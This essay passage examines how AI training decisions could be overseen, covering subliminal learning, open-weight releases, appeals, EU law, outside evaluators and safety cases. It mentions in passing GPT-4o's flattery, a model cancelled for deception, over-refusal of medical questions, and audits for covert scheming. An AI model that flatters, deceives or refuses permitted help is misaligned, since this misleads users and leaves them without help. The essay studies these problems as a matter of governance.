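A few mentions of goblins do no harm, but if a reward signal slightly favoured refusing medical questions, the refusals could spread in the same way and would be harder to notice. Deleting the original verdicts would not remove them, because by then the model would also be learning from thousands of answers those verdicts had influenced.

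Filters may not catch all of these answers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) revisits an experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, who reported that models can pass on traits through data that doesn't mention them. Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that referred to owls and trained a "student" model on the rest, and the student picked up the teacher's preference. The 2026 paper applies the method to three openly available models, and to preferences for actors and politicians as well as animals.

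In these experiments, the student and the teacher start as copies of the same model. The risk is therefore clearest when a developer repeatedly updates one model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and less clear when it trains a new model from scratch. A developer could limit the problem by recording which model wrote each training example. If it later found a fault in one of those models, it would at least know which examples to discard.

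### Releasing the weights

ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can change everybody's answers by replacing the model there. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up this control. The weights are a file, and anyone who has downloaded it can run the model without contacting the developer again. The developer can forbid some uses in a licence, but nobody has a list of the copies, and the developer can't delete them from other people's computers.

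People can also alter their copies. CFG, a European think tank, points out that this takes little money or expertise, and that thousands of versions with the safety training removed are available on Hugging Face. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by IISD, a research institute, misuse of open models is also harder to prevent and trace. Unlearning is weakest for open models too, since anyone with the weights can briefly retrain the model to restore what it had unlearned.

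A developer can publish a corrected version, and most users may adopt it, but those who prefer the fault can keep the old one. Under the earlier calculation, this case needs the most testing, because the developer can't reduce a loss from 30 to 5 after the release.

Publishing a model's weights makes the release permanent, but it also lets many more people undo particular things the model has learned, only in their own copies. A hospital that thinks an open model refuses too many questions about painkillers can retrain its copy, and it can keep using a version that the developer has withdrawn. If the model ran only on the developer's computers, the hospital would have to ask the developer for either.

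### How public decisions compare

Public bodies also make decisions that nobody can undo, such as an American jury's acquittal. The ban on a second trial protects the defendant, and training has no close equivalent, because nobody has a right to the continued influence of a mistaken verdict. (Businesses that have built products on a model may want it to stay the same, but that is a much weaker claim.)

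A central bank's decision is more like a model update. The committee can cut interest rates at its next meeting if it raised them too far, but it can't undo a recession or reopen the firms that closed. It learns of its mistakes more slowly, though, because a change in rates usually takes a year or more to have its full effect, while OpenAI took about three days to notice that GPT-4o was flattering people. A regulator can repeal a bad rule, but the comment period alone usually takes far longer than rolling back a model.

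Developers can also correct mistakes when they release new versions of a model, which they do often. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, while many statutes go decades without revision. Training decisions for a model that the developer runs itself are therefore at least as reversible as most public decisions, provided the developer notices the fault and wants to correct it.

The larger difference is who can correct a mistake. A legislature can overrule a central bank or a regulator by changing the law, and a court can strike down an unlawful rule. When GPT-4o began flattering people, users could complain, but only OpenAI could bring back the old model. It did so quickly, even though people in the trial had liked the new one. If OpenAI had kept a popular but harmful model, users would have had no established procedure for making it reverse that decision.

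Users have some power because they can switch to a competitor. Park's results suggest that switching can make a difference, since the OpenAI model gave way to pressure far more often than the Claude model. But users who leave change only the answers they receive themselves. Those who stay still get the model the developer prefers, and a flattering model may lose few customers.

Public bodies are often better at repairing effects, too. A veteran who was wrongly denied a benefit and later wins it can usually collect the missed payments, because the Board of Veterans' Appeals knows whose claim it decided and what the claim was worth. OpenAI could identify which users had talked to the faulty version of GPT-4o, at least where it still had their conversations, but it would have struggled to work out who had acted on what the model told them. A developer that publishes a model's weights wouldn't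 even know who had used the model.

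## Whether a training verdict can be appealed

A veteran who wins an appeal over a denied benefit gets the money. The appeal also makes the Board of Veterans' Appeals explain its decisions, because the court above it sends back those with inadequate reasons. If the court publishes its ruling, the Board's judges also learn how to interpret the law in later cases.

An appeal can correct an error, produce reasons for a decision, or clarify the rules for later cases, and it can do one of these without the others. A court can correct a mistake in an unpublished order that helps nobody else, or make an agency explain a decision without changing the result. There is little point in appealing a training verdict just to correct it, because reversing one verdict barely changes the model's answers. Reasons and clearer rules could still be useful, if anyone were in a position to ask for them.

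### Who could bring the appeal

When a rater prefers the frank answer about ibuprofen, no patient is waiting for the result. The rater may have made up the question, as Meta's raters did for *Llama 2*. Months later the model answers a real person, who has no way of knowing about the rater's verdict.

Standing, the legal right to bring a case, usually requires that a decision has specifically harmed the person bringing it. By that test, nobody has standing when the rater issues the verdict, and afterwards the verdict affects many people slightly but no one distinctly. Raters could object when a company discards their verdicts, but they would be defending their own judgment rather than users' interests.

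American law has long held that a rule applying to many people at once does not require individual hearings. The legal scholar Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), traces this principle to two Supreme Court cases. In 1908 the court held that Denver owed property owners a hearing because it had taxed them based on their particular circumstances. In 1915 it refused a hearing over a tax that applied across the board. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that where a rule covers more than a few people, it is "impracticable that every one should have a direct ...". Congress later let the public comment on proposed rules as a substitute for individual hearings.

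A training verdict resembles the Denver case in that someone chooses between two particular answers, but its effect is more like that of the general tax, because it changes how the model answers everyone who asks something similar. On this reasoning, users should be able to comment on the rules before training but have no claim to a hearing on each verdict. However, the specification leaves many verdicts open, so raters and judge models make some of the rules while judging, and nobody can comment on those in advance.

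Citron found the same mixture in government software, which she says combines rule-making with individual decisions and follows the safeguards of neither. Programmers who built Colorado's benefits system changed more than 900 rules while turning them into code, perhaps without meaning to. The software also asked whether applicants were "beggars", which no federal or state policy required. Citron imagines a woman of sixty who loses her apartment, spends two weeks with her sister and then lives on the street. Federal law would treat her as homeless, which can mean more food stamps, but the system classifies her as not homeless. A case worker may have entered the facts wrongly, or a programmer may have written a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives. A factual error would entitle her to a hearing, and a new rule should have gone out for public comment, but the system kept no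 record that would show which had happened.

Nobody can find a rule about ibuprofen by reading a model's weights, whereas an expert with enough time could find the bad rule in Colorado's code.

Even where an expert could help, one person rarely has enough at stake to justify the expense. American courts decide how much procedure to require by weighing the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost. Suppose analysing the software costs $100,000, and a faulty rule has cost each of 5,000 people $300. A court would not order the analysis for any one of them, although together they have lost $1.5 million. Citron argues that this test works poorly in such cases, because understanding the system has a high fixed cost while the benefits build up over many decisions.

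### What the existing channels reach

The most direct way for a user to object to a chatbot's answer is the thumbs-down button. Developers can use these ratings in training, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it later rolled back. But the user gets no reply, and the developer decides how much each rating counts.

People can sometimes comment on the rules instead. OpenAI invited public feedback on its Model Spec in 2024, and the 21 principles that Buyl and colleagues tested came from a project that asked the public how an AI should behave. This resembles an agency's comment period, but a developer can ignore any comment, while an agency may lose in court if it ignores a serious objection.

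In 2020 Meta set up the Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. The Board can publish its reasons, and Meta has agreed to carry out its rulings on particular posts. But Meta can decline its policy advice, so Meta decides whether anything changes for later posts. A similar board for AI could rule on whether a model's answer followed the specification, but the user would already have the answer, and the ruling would not change the weights until the developer retrained the model.

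The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain why they removed a post, and all but the smallest must let users appeal. These rights concern what a platform does to someone's post or account, so they don't help a person who got a useless answer about ibuprofen from an AI model.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Anyone who thinks such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use these systems, the right exists even if a human took part in the decision.

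The demand for an explanation goes to the organisation using the system, not to the developer. An employer may be able to explain how it used a model to reject an applicant, but it probably doesn't know which training verdicts led the model to prefer some applicants to others.

It is also unclear when this right begins. *EU AI Act Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July of that year and postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. An unofficial list of the 11 changes, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, includes none to Article 86, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk,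 so a company could argue that the right covers no system until December 2027.

Another part of the amendment can affect training itself. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says these safeguards should correct reported misuse. Its examples include refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down certain requests. An outsider's report can therefore give a developer a legal reason to retrain its model, but the outsider can't insist on retraining because a filter might be enough.

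| Channel | Who can use it | What it can change | Whether it reaches training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Any user | The scores used in training, if the developer chooses | Yes, but without a reply or reasons |
| Comment on a specification | Anyone, when the developer invites it | The written rules | Only if the developer trains on the new rules |
| Oversight Board | People contesting decisions about posts | One post, plus advice on policy | No |
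| Digital Services Act complaints | Users of a platform | A decision about a post or account | No |
| Article 86 | A person affected by a decision | Nothing directly, but it gives them an explanation | No |
| EU ban on abusive images | Anyone who reports misuse | The developer's safeguards | Sometimes |

### Whether individual appeals are only for show

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that giving social media users ever more rights of appeal produces "accountability theatre". In her view, lawmakers think of a platform as a kind of court that applies rules to one post at a time, so they try to improve it by adding court procedures. But the company makes its most important decisions when it designs the system, before any case comes up, and correcting individual errors doesn't change that design.

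Her earlier article, *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021), starts from the fact that a platform of this size will make mistakes whatever it does, so the useful questions are how many to accept and which kind to prefer. *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (Pluralistic, 2022) summarizes her argument and gives examples. Platforms blocked volunteers who were making masks because they had banned mask advertisements, and they removed history videos while trying to remove Holocaust denial. A stricter filter will catch more deniers and more historians. Restoring one historian's video on appeal doesn't change how strict the filter is.

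This argument is even stronger for AI training, because reversing a training verdict gives nothing back to anyone, while a platform that reverses its decision at least restores the post. A developer's early choices, such as the wording of the specification and the instructions to judge models, are also fairly easy to identify.

Douek proposes that platforms produce annual plans and compliance reports and undergo audits, with a government agency enforcing these requirements. Kate Klonick replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, published in the Harvard Law Review Forum in 2023. She agrees that individual decisions are a poor way to change a system, and that at scale an appeal often comes too late and offers too little. She spends much of the reply disputing whether earlier scholars, including herself, ever held the view that Douek attacks, but she also objects to the remedy.

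Klonick argues, against Douek, that a system includes its individual cases, so studying the whole is no reason to neglect them. She notes that Douek herself argued in 2020 that the Oversight Board could check decisions that Facebook had been making behind closed doors. Klonick also argues that plans and audits can be for show, and cites Ethan Bernstein's work on factories, which found that watching workers more closely can lead them to hide more. The quality reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals are a good example of audits done for show.

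Klonick worries most about a government agency enforcing "quality" in online speech, since, as Douek admits, people disagree deeply about what quality is. The same danger exists with AI, because an agency that could order a model to be franker about medicines might also order it to be kinder about the government. This is a good reason to restrict what such an agency could demand, but it doesn't make individual appeals any more effective.

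### Appealing as a group

Adam Zimmerman's *The Class Appeal* (2022) describes what happens when people must challenge a government agency one at a time. American veterans who complained about long delays often received their decisions just before a court was due to hear their complaints. This ended their cases and left the delays in place for everyone else. Between the 2015 and 2017 fiscal years, the court received more than 1,000 petitions asking it to order the government to act. It reviewed only 40% of them and granted one a year.

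Winning an appeal doesn't necessarily help the next person either. Johnson, a railway worker's widow, was raising five children on a monthly pension of $391.11. When her youngest daughter turned sixteen, the Railroad Retirement Board cut it to $84.11, although an appeal court had repeatedly held that such benefits should continue until the child was eighteen. One official claimed the precedent supported the cut. Another dismissed the precedent partly because it had not been a class action, a case brought on behalf of everyone in the same position. Johnson then brought a class action. The appeal court criticised the agency's "bold challenge to judicial authority", but held that the law required her to bring her claim to the appeal court individually.

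Zimmerman wants appeal courts to hear class actions themselves. An agency could not end such a case by giving in to one person, class members could pool their evidence, and the court's order would cover all of them.

A group complaint would suit AI training better than an individual one. A developer gains little from correcting one verdict but may be able to trace a model's habit to a whole class of verdicts, so a complaint on behalf of everyone who asks about painkillers would address a problem the developer could fix. Users can also gather evidence more easily than veterans, because they can ask a model about ibuprofen 100 times, while a veteran can't submit the same disability claim 100 times to see how often the Board rejects it. If the model refuses 30 times, its usual refusal rate is probably between 21% and 39%, as long as the developer doesn't change the model in the meantime.

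### What random samples miss

If complaints are mainly useful as evidence about groups, a developer might prefer to drop them and audit a random sample. But auditors can find only the problems they are able to recognise. *The Problem of Platform Knowledge* describes how Facebook missed incitement in Myanmar. Its software couldn't even parse the text encoding that people used for these posts, and civil society groups eventually sent an English speaker to raise the alarm. A random sample would presumably have included some of the posts, but reviewers who couldn't read them would have learned nothing. The people who raised the alarm were not appealing against a decision about themselves, so a strict rule of standing would have excluded them. (Facebook's executives had already had some warning, so a complaint can arrive and still achieve nothing.)

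Complaints can also reveal serious errors that are too rare to appear in a random sample. For example, a parent may notice immediately if a model's answer gives an adult's dose for a toddler.

However, people don't complain about harm they haven't noticed. Many users liked being flattered by GPT-4o, and a rejected job applicant can't see how a model judged the other applicants. Reviewing a random sample of a model's outputs can find such harm because it doesn't depend on complaints.

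Appeals can also show that an audit is misleading, as they did at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. If Congress had replaced those appeals with sampling, the Board's own accuracy rate would have been the only figure available.

One argument for appeals does not depend on accuracy. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation predicts that they would be better off. A person who has lost a benefit deserves an answer about their own case, and being told that the agency gets 92% of cases right does not give them one. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) want regulators to test software that scores people, and they also want individuals to be able to challenge the resulting decisions.

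This argument is strong when an employer or benefits office uses a model to decide about someone. It doesn't give anyone a right to appeal a rater's verdict, because a rater who compares two answers about ibuprofen isn't deciding about anyone. The woman who later asks about her back and gets a refusal has a weaker claim than a rejected applicant, since she can still ask a pharmacist. But she can complain about the refusal without knowing about the verdicts behind it. The developer couldn't honestly tell her why the model refused, because the weights contain no reasons, but it could tell her whether the specification supports the refusal. If the specification doesn't settle the question, the developer would have to write the missing rule to answer her properly, and could then train the model to follow it for later users.

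## Do these differences call for new institutions?

Even if the comparison with central banks, regulators and juries fails completely, society may not need a new institution to oversee AI training. It could find a closer comparison or adapt an existing body, and either is usually cheaper than starting from nothing.

Commercial banks are the closer comparison, and Anthropic has drawn it too. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, in October 2026 the company gave six outside evaluators office space and company laptops, and compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

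*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes three changes to American law for government agencies that use AI. An agency would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. It would have to repeat a public procedure whenever a model update effectively changed the rule the model applies. Courts would defer to an agency for auditing its system to a set standard rather than for its expertise. None of these changes requires a new agency, and a legislature could impose similar duties on developers.

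Courts can also act without new institutions. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on the AI industry blog thezvi, reports that in September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Some observers doubt that constitutional free speech protections would allow such an order.

Reformers have five main options, each aimed at a different weakness.

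| Proposal | Weakness it addresses | Who could invoke it | Access it needs | Nearest working precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sampling of verdicts | Scale and compression | The sampling body, or a group with evidence | Verdicts, raters' instructions and judge models | Outside assessors who see some training data |
| Public making of the specification | No public delegator | Anyone, once a draft is out | The draft and the developer's reasons | Agency rule-making |
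| Public record of hard cases | Missing reasons | Raters, users or the developer | The disputed answers only | Courts, and Meta's Oversight Board |
| Approval before training continues | Speed and costly reversal | Senior staff now, a regulator if the law changed | Training data, scoring rules and test results | OpenAI's internal vetoes |
| Evaluators inside the developer | No outside review | The developer, unless a law requires it | Internal systems and staff | METR at Anthropic |

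### Sampling verdicts from outside

An outside body could randomly sample verdicts and publish how often raters and judge models disagree, how often they depart from the specification, and which principles they favour when two conflict. Buyl and colleagues propose that developers publish these measures themselves, but the case of the Board of Veterans' Appeals shows why an outside body would be more credible.

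The body would need the stored verdicts, the instructions to raters and judge models, and permission to run the judge models on its own examples. It would not need the model's internal design, which developers guard most closely.

Part of this access already exists. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will see relevant training data and records of how staff intervened in training. They will test, among other claims, the claim that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers.

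To test that claim, Apollo has to find out what training rewarded, so it will review training judgments, but only on one question. Someone with the same access could find out whether training rewarded refusals to discuss painkillers, but OpenAI has not given any of the four assessors that job.

Outside reviewers also face the problem of scale. Three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A body that samples verdicts could avoid this, because people can read a few thousand verdicts, which is enough to estimate how often a common error occurs.

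### Writing the specification in public

Sampling can show that raters depart from a specification, but not that the specification is good. Gilad Abiri's proposal for "public constitutional AI" would have the public write it. A country's ordinary citizens would deliberate over the principles, and anyone who trained a frontier model (one of the most capable) for use there would have to train it on the result. Abiri finds two deficits in a constitution that a company writes for itself. People can't follow how the model reaches its decisions, and the principles don't come from any political community. Public drafting helps more with the second deficit, because training a model on a public text doesn't make its decisions easier to follow.

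It would, however, give the overseers a public delegator, which they now lack entirely.

Developers have tried smaller versions. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe how Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose rules for Claude's constitution and vote on them. They doubt that such exercises disperse much power. Companies decide which questions to ask and which answers are feasible, and interviews with people in the industry suggest that companies usually want quick comments on narrow points. A forum that seeks consensus can also hide the fact that some people were left out. Its members may not know how a chatbot's refusal to discuss painkillers affects somebody who lives an hour from the nearest pharmacy.

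Cohen and Suzor therefore want the public to be able to contest decisions as well as contribute to them. They mean that outsiders can challenge a decision that fails the public interest, and that the people in charge have a reason to respond. For this to work, people must be able to organise, someone other than the decision-maker must hold part of the power, and critics must have information the company doesn't control. A citizens' assembly fails the second requirement if the developer can ignore its advice. Agency rule-making does better because courts can review the rules.

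But rule-making is slow. Caputo gives the example of the American limit on fine particles in the air, where changing one number took three years and involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. At the rate it updated GPT-4o in that model's first year, OpenAI could have released 15 versions while the public discussed one rule.

A legislature could reserve the full procedure for large changes, as Caputo suggests for government models. It would have to define a large change by the model's behaviour, because the update that made GPT-4o flatter people did not alter the specification. For example, the law could require public comment when a model's refusal rate on a published set of medical questions changes by more than five percentage points.

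Abiri's single constitution would also narrow users' choice. Someone who finds one model too cautious can now try a competitor's. Requiring each developer to publish drafts of its own specification, take public comments and give reasons would preserve that choice, but each company would still control its text.

### Keeping a record of hard cases

A specification will leave some cases undecided, no matter how the public drafts it. Abiri proposes settling them through a system of AI courts, which would build up case law for developers to use in training. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe similar research that collects past decisions to guide a model's later ones. They caution that AI systems can't yet make the complex moral judgments this kind of reasoning requires.

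People could make those judgments instead, without a court. When raters split almost evenly between two answers, or a judge model gave different verdicts on the same pair, the developer would send the pair to a small panel. The panel would choose an answer, name the principle that decided it, and state which facts would have changed the result. For the woman with the sore back, one such fact is that she had taken an ordinary dose. If she had taken four times as much, the right answer would be to tell her to get help at once.

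The developer should put the panel's decision and its reasons into the instructions for raters and judge models, where they could change thousands of verdicts. Precedent works in much the same way, through the decisions of later judges. Adding the decision to the training data as one more verdict would achieve almost nothing.

The panel would need to see only the disputed questions and answers, with personal details removed. Meta's Oversight Board is only a partial precedent because its rulings bind Meta on individual posts, whereas an AI panel would need power over the general instructions.

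If the panel published every case, a developer could train a model that handles those questions well but similar ones badly. The panel could hold some decisions back and use them to test the model.

### Approval before training continues

A panel could spend weeks on a case that a training run had already scored thousands of times. Someone needs the power to halt the run early if the scoring rule is faulty.

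Some industries use safety cases to decide whether a dangerous system may operate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea before deployment, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI regards matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power as a distant goal, because more capable models keep behaving in new and complex ways.

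*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes a procedure that is fairly demanding on paper. The training team documents how it has aligned, contained and monitored the model. Someone from another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. The documents then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, the company must carry out its plan for pausing the affected runs.

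Unlike most safety reviews, this one covers training judgments. People and automated tools check the training data, and staff adjust the graders, the programs or models that score answers. But they are looking for flaws that teach a model to cheat or deceive, so they could easily miss a grader that scored honest refusals slightly too highly.

OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run in August rested on the same idea, since the company wanted "more evidence of alignment" before proceeding (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. It also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release.

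Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. In his post on Astra 6.1, thezvi proposes extending vetoes to the board and technical staff, which would spread the power more widely inside the company but give none to the public. The proposal Amodei published on 30 November would go further. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would test the most advanced models, and the law would provide a power to block the training or use of a model whose abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle.

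Staged release and expiry dates on approvals would help with mistakes that are hard to undo. A developer that starts with a few users can find faults before many people have acted on bad answers. If each approval lapsed after a year, the developer would have to show that its argument for approval still held, much as a legislature must renew a law with a sunset clause to keep it in force. Expiry has little effect once a developer has published a model's weights, so the developer should finish any staged trial before publishing them.

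### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators would report incidents, examine a model's alignment during training, and check whether the company followed its own safety practices, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same.

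Anthropic has kept most of this promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that since October, METR's six researchers have had roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Raters' verdicts aren't excluded, so METR can presumably examine them, except perhaps where they come from customers' conversations.

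METR's published work on Anthropic came from a separate, earlier arrangement. METR studied internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Redactions limited the detail METR could give.

OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce, another research group, will assess the quality of its alignment tests. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can often approve the teams' members and choose which staff the teams may speak to. thezvi points out in his post on the agreements that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was a main purpose of the original promise.

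The White House accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September, is further from training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed to independent assessments of its "safety controls", which can be excellent even when a company's raters reward the wrong answers.

State legislators have also taken up outside audits, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. The California bill, as introduced in 2025, would have auditors enrol with the state so that the public could report their misconduct. Audit laws will cover training verdicts only if they direct auditors to examine those verdicts. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI followed its published legal framework would seldom have a reason to examine them, because that document, the *frontier governance framework*, deals with catastrophic and systemic risks,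 mainly from models OpenAI has already released.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) was still asking Congress to turn voluntary steps into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and risk assessments that cover training inside the company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports these principles but doubts they would constrain companies much, because a company can satisfy a reporting rule without taking it seriously. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept another for its own use. Others think the plan is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

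Voluntary oversight of AI developers lacks some features of bank supervision. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and that large banks get teams of examiners, who rotate. A bank also can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own.

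### Why reform might fail

For most faults, ordinary quality control is probably enough, and a public procedure would waste everybody's time. Customers dislike pointless refusals, so a developer has a commercial reason to fix them. OpenAI acted without orders when it restored the old GPT-4o, and when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own tests showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Quality control is less likely to be enough when the developer and the public disagree about what counts as a fault. Users may enjoy flattery that harms them, and a company may prefer refusals that leave patients without help but protect it from lawsuits.

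Outside review can also become secretive or dependent on developers. METR takes no payment from developers, but Scripps News reports that they give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs to do this work. Employees may also be afraid to talk. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* recounts that in autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of passing secrets about model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI maintains that they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The fired researchers dispute this and worry that the company will use the case to keep outside reviewers away.

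Giving the job to a government agency would reduce developers' influence but increase politicians'. As Caputo explains, in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect members of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. So if Congress now created an agency to approve specifications, it probably could not give the agency's members the job security that Tucker's case for independence depends on. A president who disliked a model's answers about his policies could replace the people who judged those answers. This is a strong reason to let a public body measure verdicts and demand explanations, but not choose the answers.

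A third worry is that regulation protects the companies that are already ahead. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Clark and Amodei are sincere. They may be, but a rule proposed in good faith can still keep out competitors. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million.

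In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself when Anthropic is winning the race. Anthropic has given critics some grounds for suspicion. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a model. Amodei has since argued that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027.

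Lawmakers can limit the damage by applying the expensive duties only to the largest developers. The damage would also vary among the five proposals. Pre-training approval favours companies with large compliance departments, while a public record of hard cases would help small companies, which could train their models on decisions they could not afford to produce themselves.

### A disputed rule about painkillers

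Suppose a patients' charity asks a model 100 versions of the ibuprofen question, and the model refuses 30 times. The charity thinks that people who get no answer will guess. A poisons service thinks the refusals are sensible, because the model can't examine anyone's kidneys. The best parts of the proposals would fit together like this:

1. **Complaint.** The charity sends its evidence to the developer, which has to reply within two weeks and state whether its specification supports the refusals. The specification mentions only being helpful and avoiding harm, so the developer has to admit that it has no rule.
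2. **Sampling.** An outside body draws 1,000 training examples in which one answer gave a dose and the other refused. It finds that human raters preferred the refusal in 48% of them and the judge model in 71%, each accurate to about three percentage points. The judge model is therefore the first place to look, though only retraining could prove that it caused the refusals.
3. **Draft rule.** The developer proposes that for medicines sold without a prescription, the model should give the limits printed on the packet, ask about the conditions the packet warns of, and send anyone who may have exceeded the maximum for urgent help. It takes comments for 30 days and has to answer serious objections in writing.
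4. **Hard cases.** A panel that includes a pharmacist decides a dozen examples and explains each one. It might allow a frank answer to the woman with the sore back, require the child's weight before any answer about a toddler, and rule out a dose for someone who has hinted at self-harm.
5. **Approval and trial.** The developer gives the rule and the cases to its judge models and retrains. Before release, a reviewer checks that refusals have fallen and that dangerous doses have not become more common. The developer then tries the new model on a small share of users.
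6. **Renewal.** The charity asks its 100 questions again. If the model now refuses five times, its true refusal rate is probably between 2% and 11%. The rule expires after two years, or sooner if the advice on the packet changes.

The trial in step five illustrates the benefit of staging. Suppose people ask the model a million questions a day about medicines, and the new version gives a dangerous dose once in every 100,000 answers. Released to everyone, it would give about ten dangerous answers a day, or 300 in a month. Released to 1% of users, it would give about three in a month, and the developer would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one if it checked every answer.

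The poisons service could use the same procedure in the other direction if it found that the new model was too free with doses.

Much of this relies on institutions that already exist. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI system used in medical diagnosis should comply with the legal standards of care that apply to diagnosis. The developer could borrow wording from the packet, which medicines regulators already control. Charities can already test models, and developers can appoint panels. But the developer has no legal duty to answer the complaint, and nobody outside the company has a right to see the verdicts. A medicines regulator could hold that right for questions about medicines, if it hired people who understood training data or licensed a group like METR to do the work. It would have no reason to examine verdicts about tenancy law or elections, though, so the more subjects a model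 covers, the stronger the case for one new body that samples verdicts on all of them.
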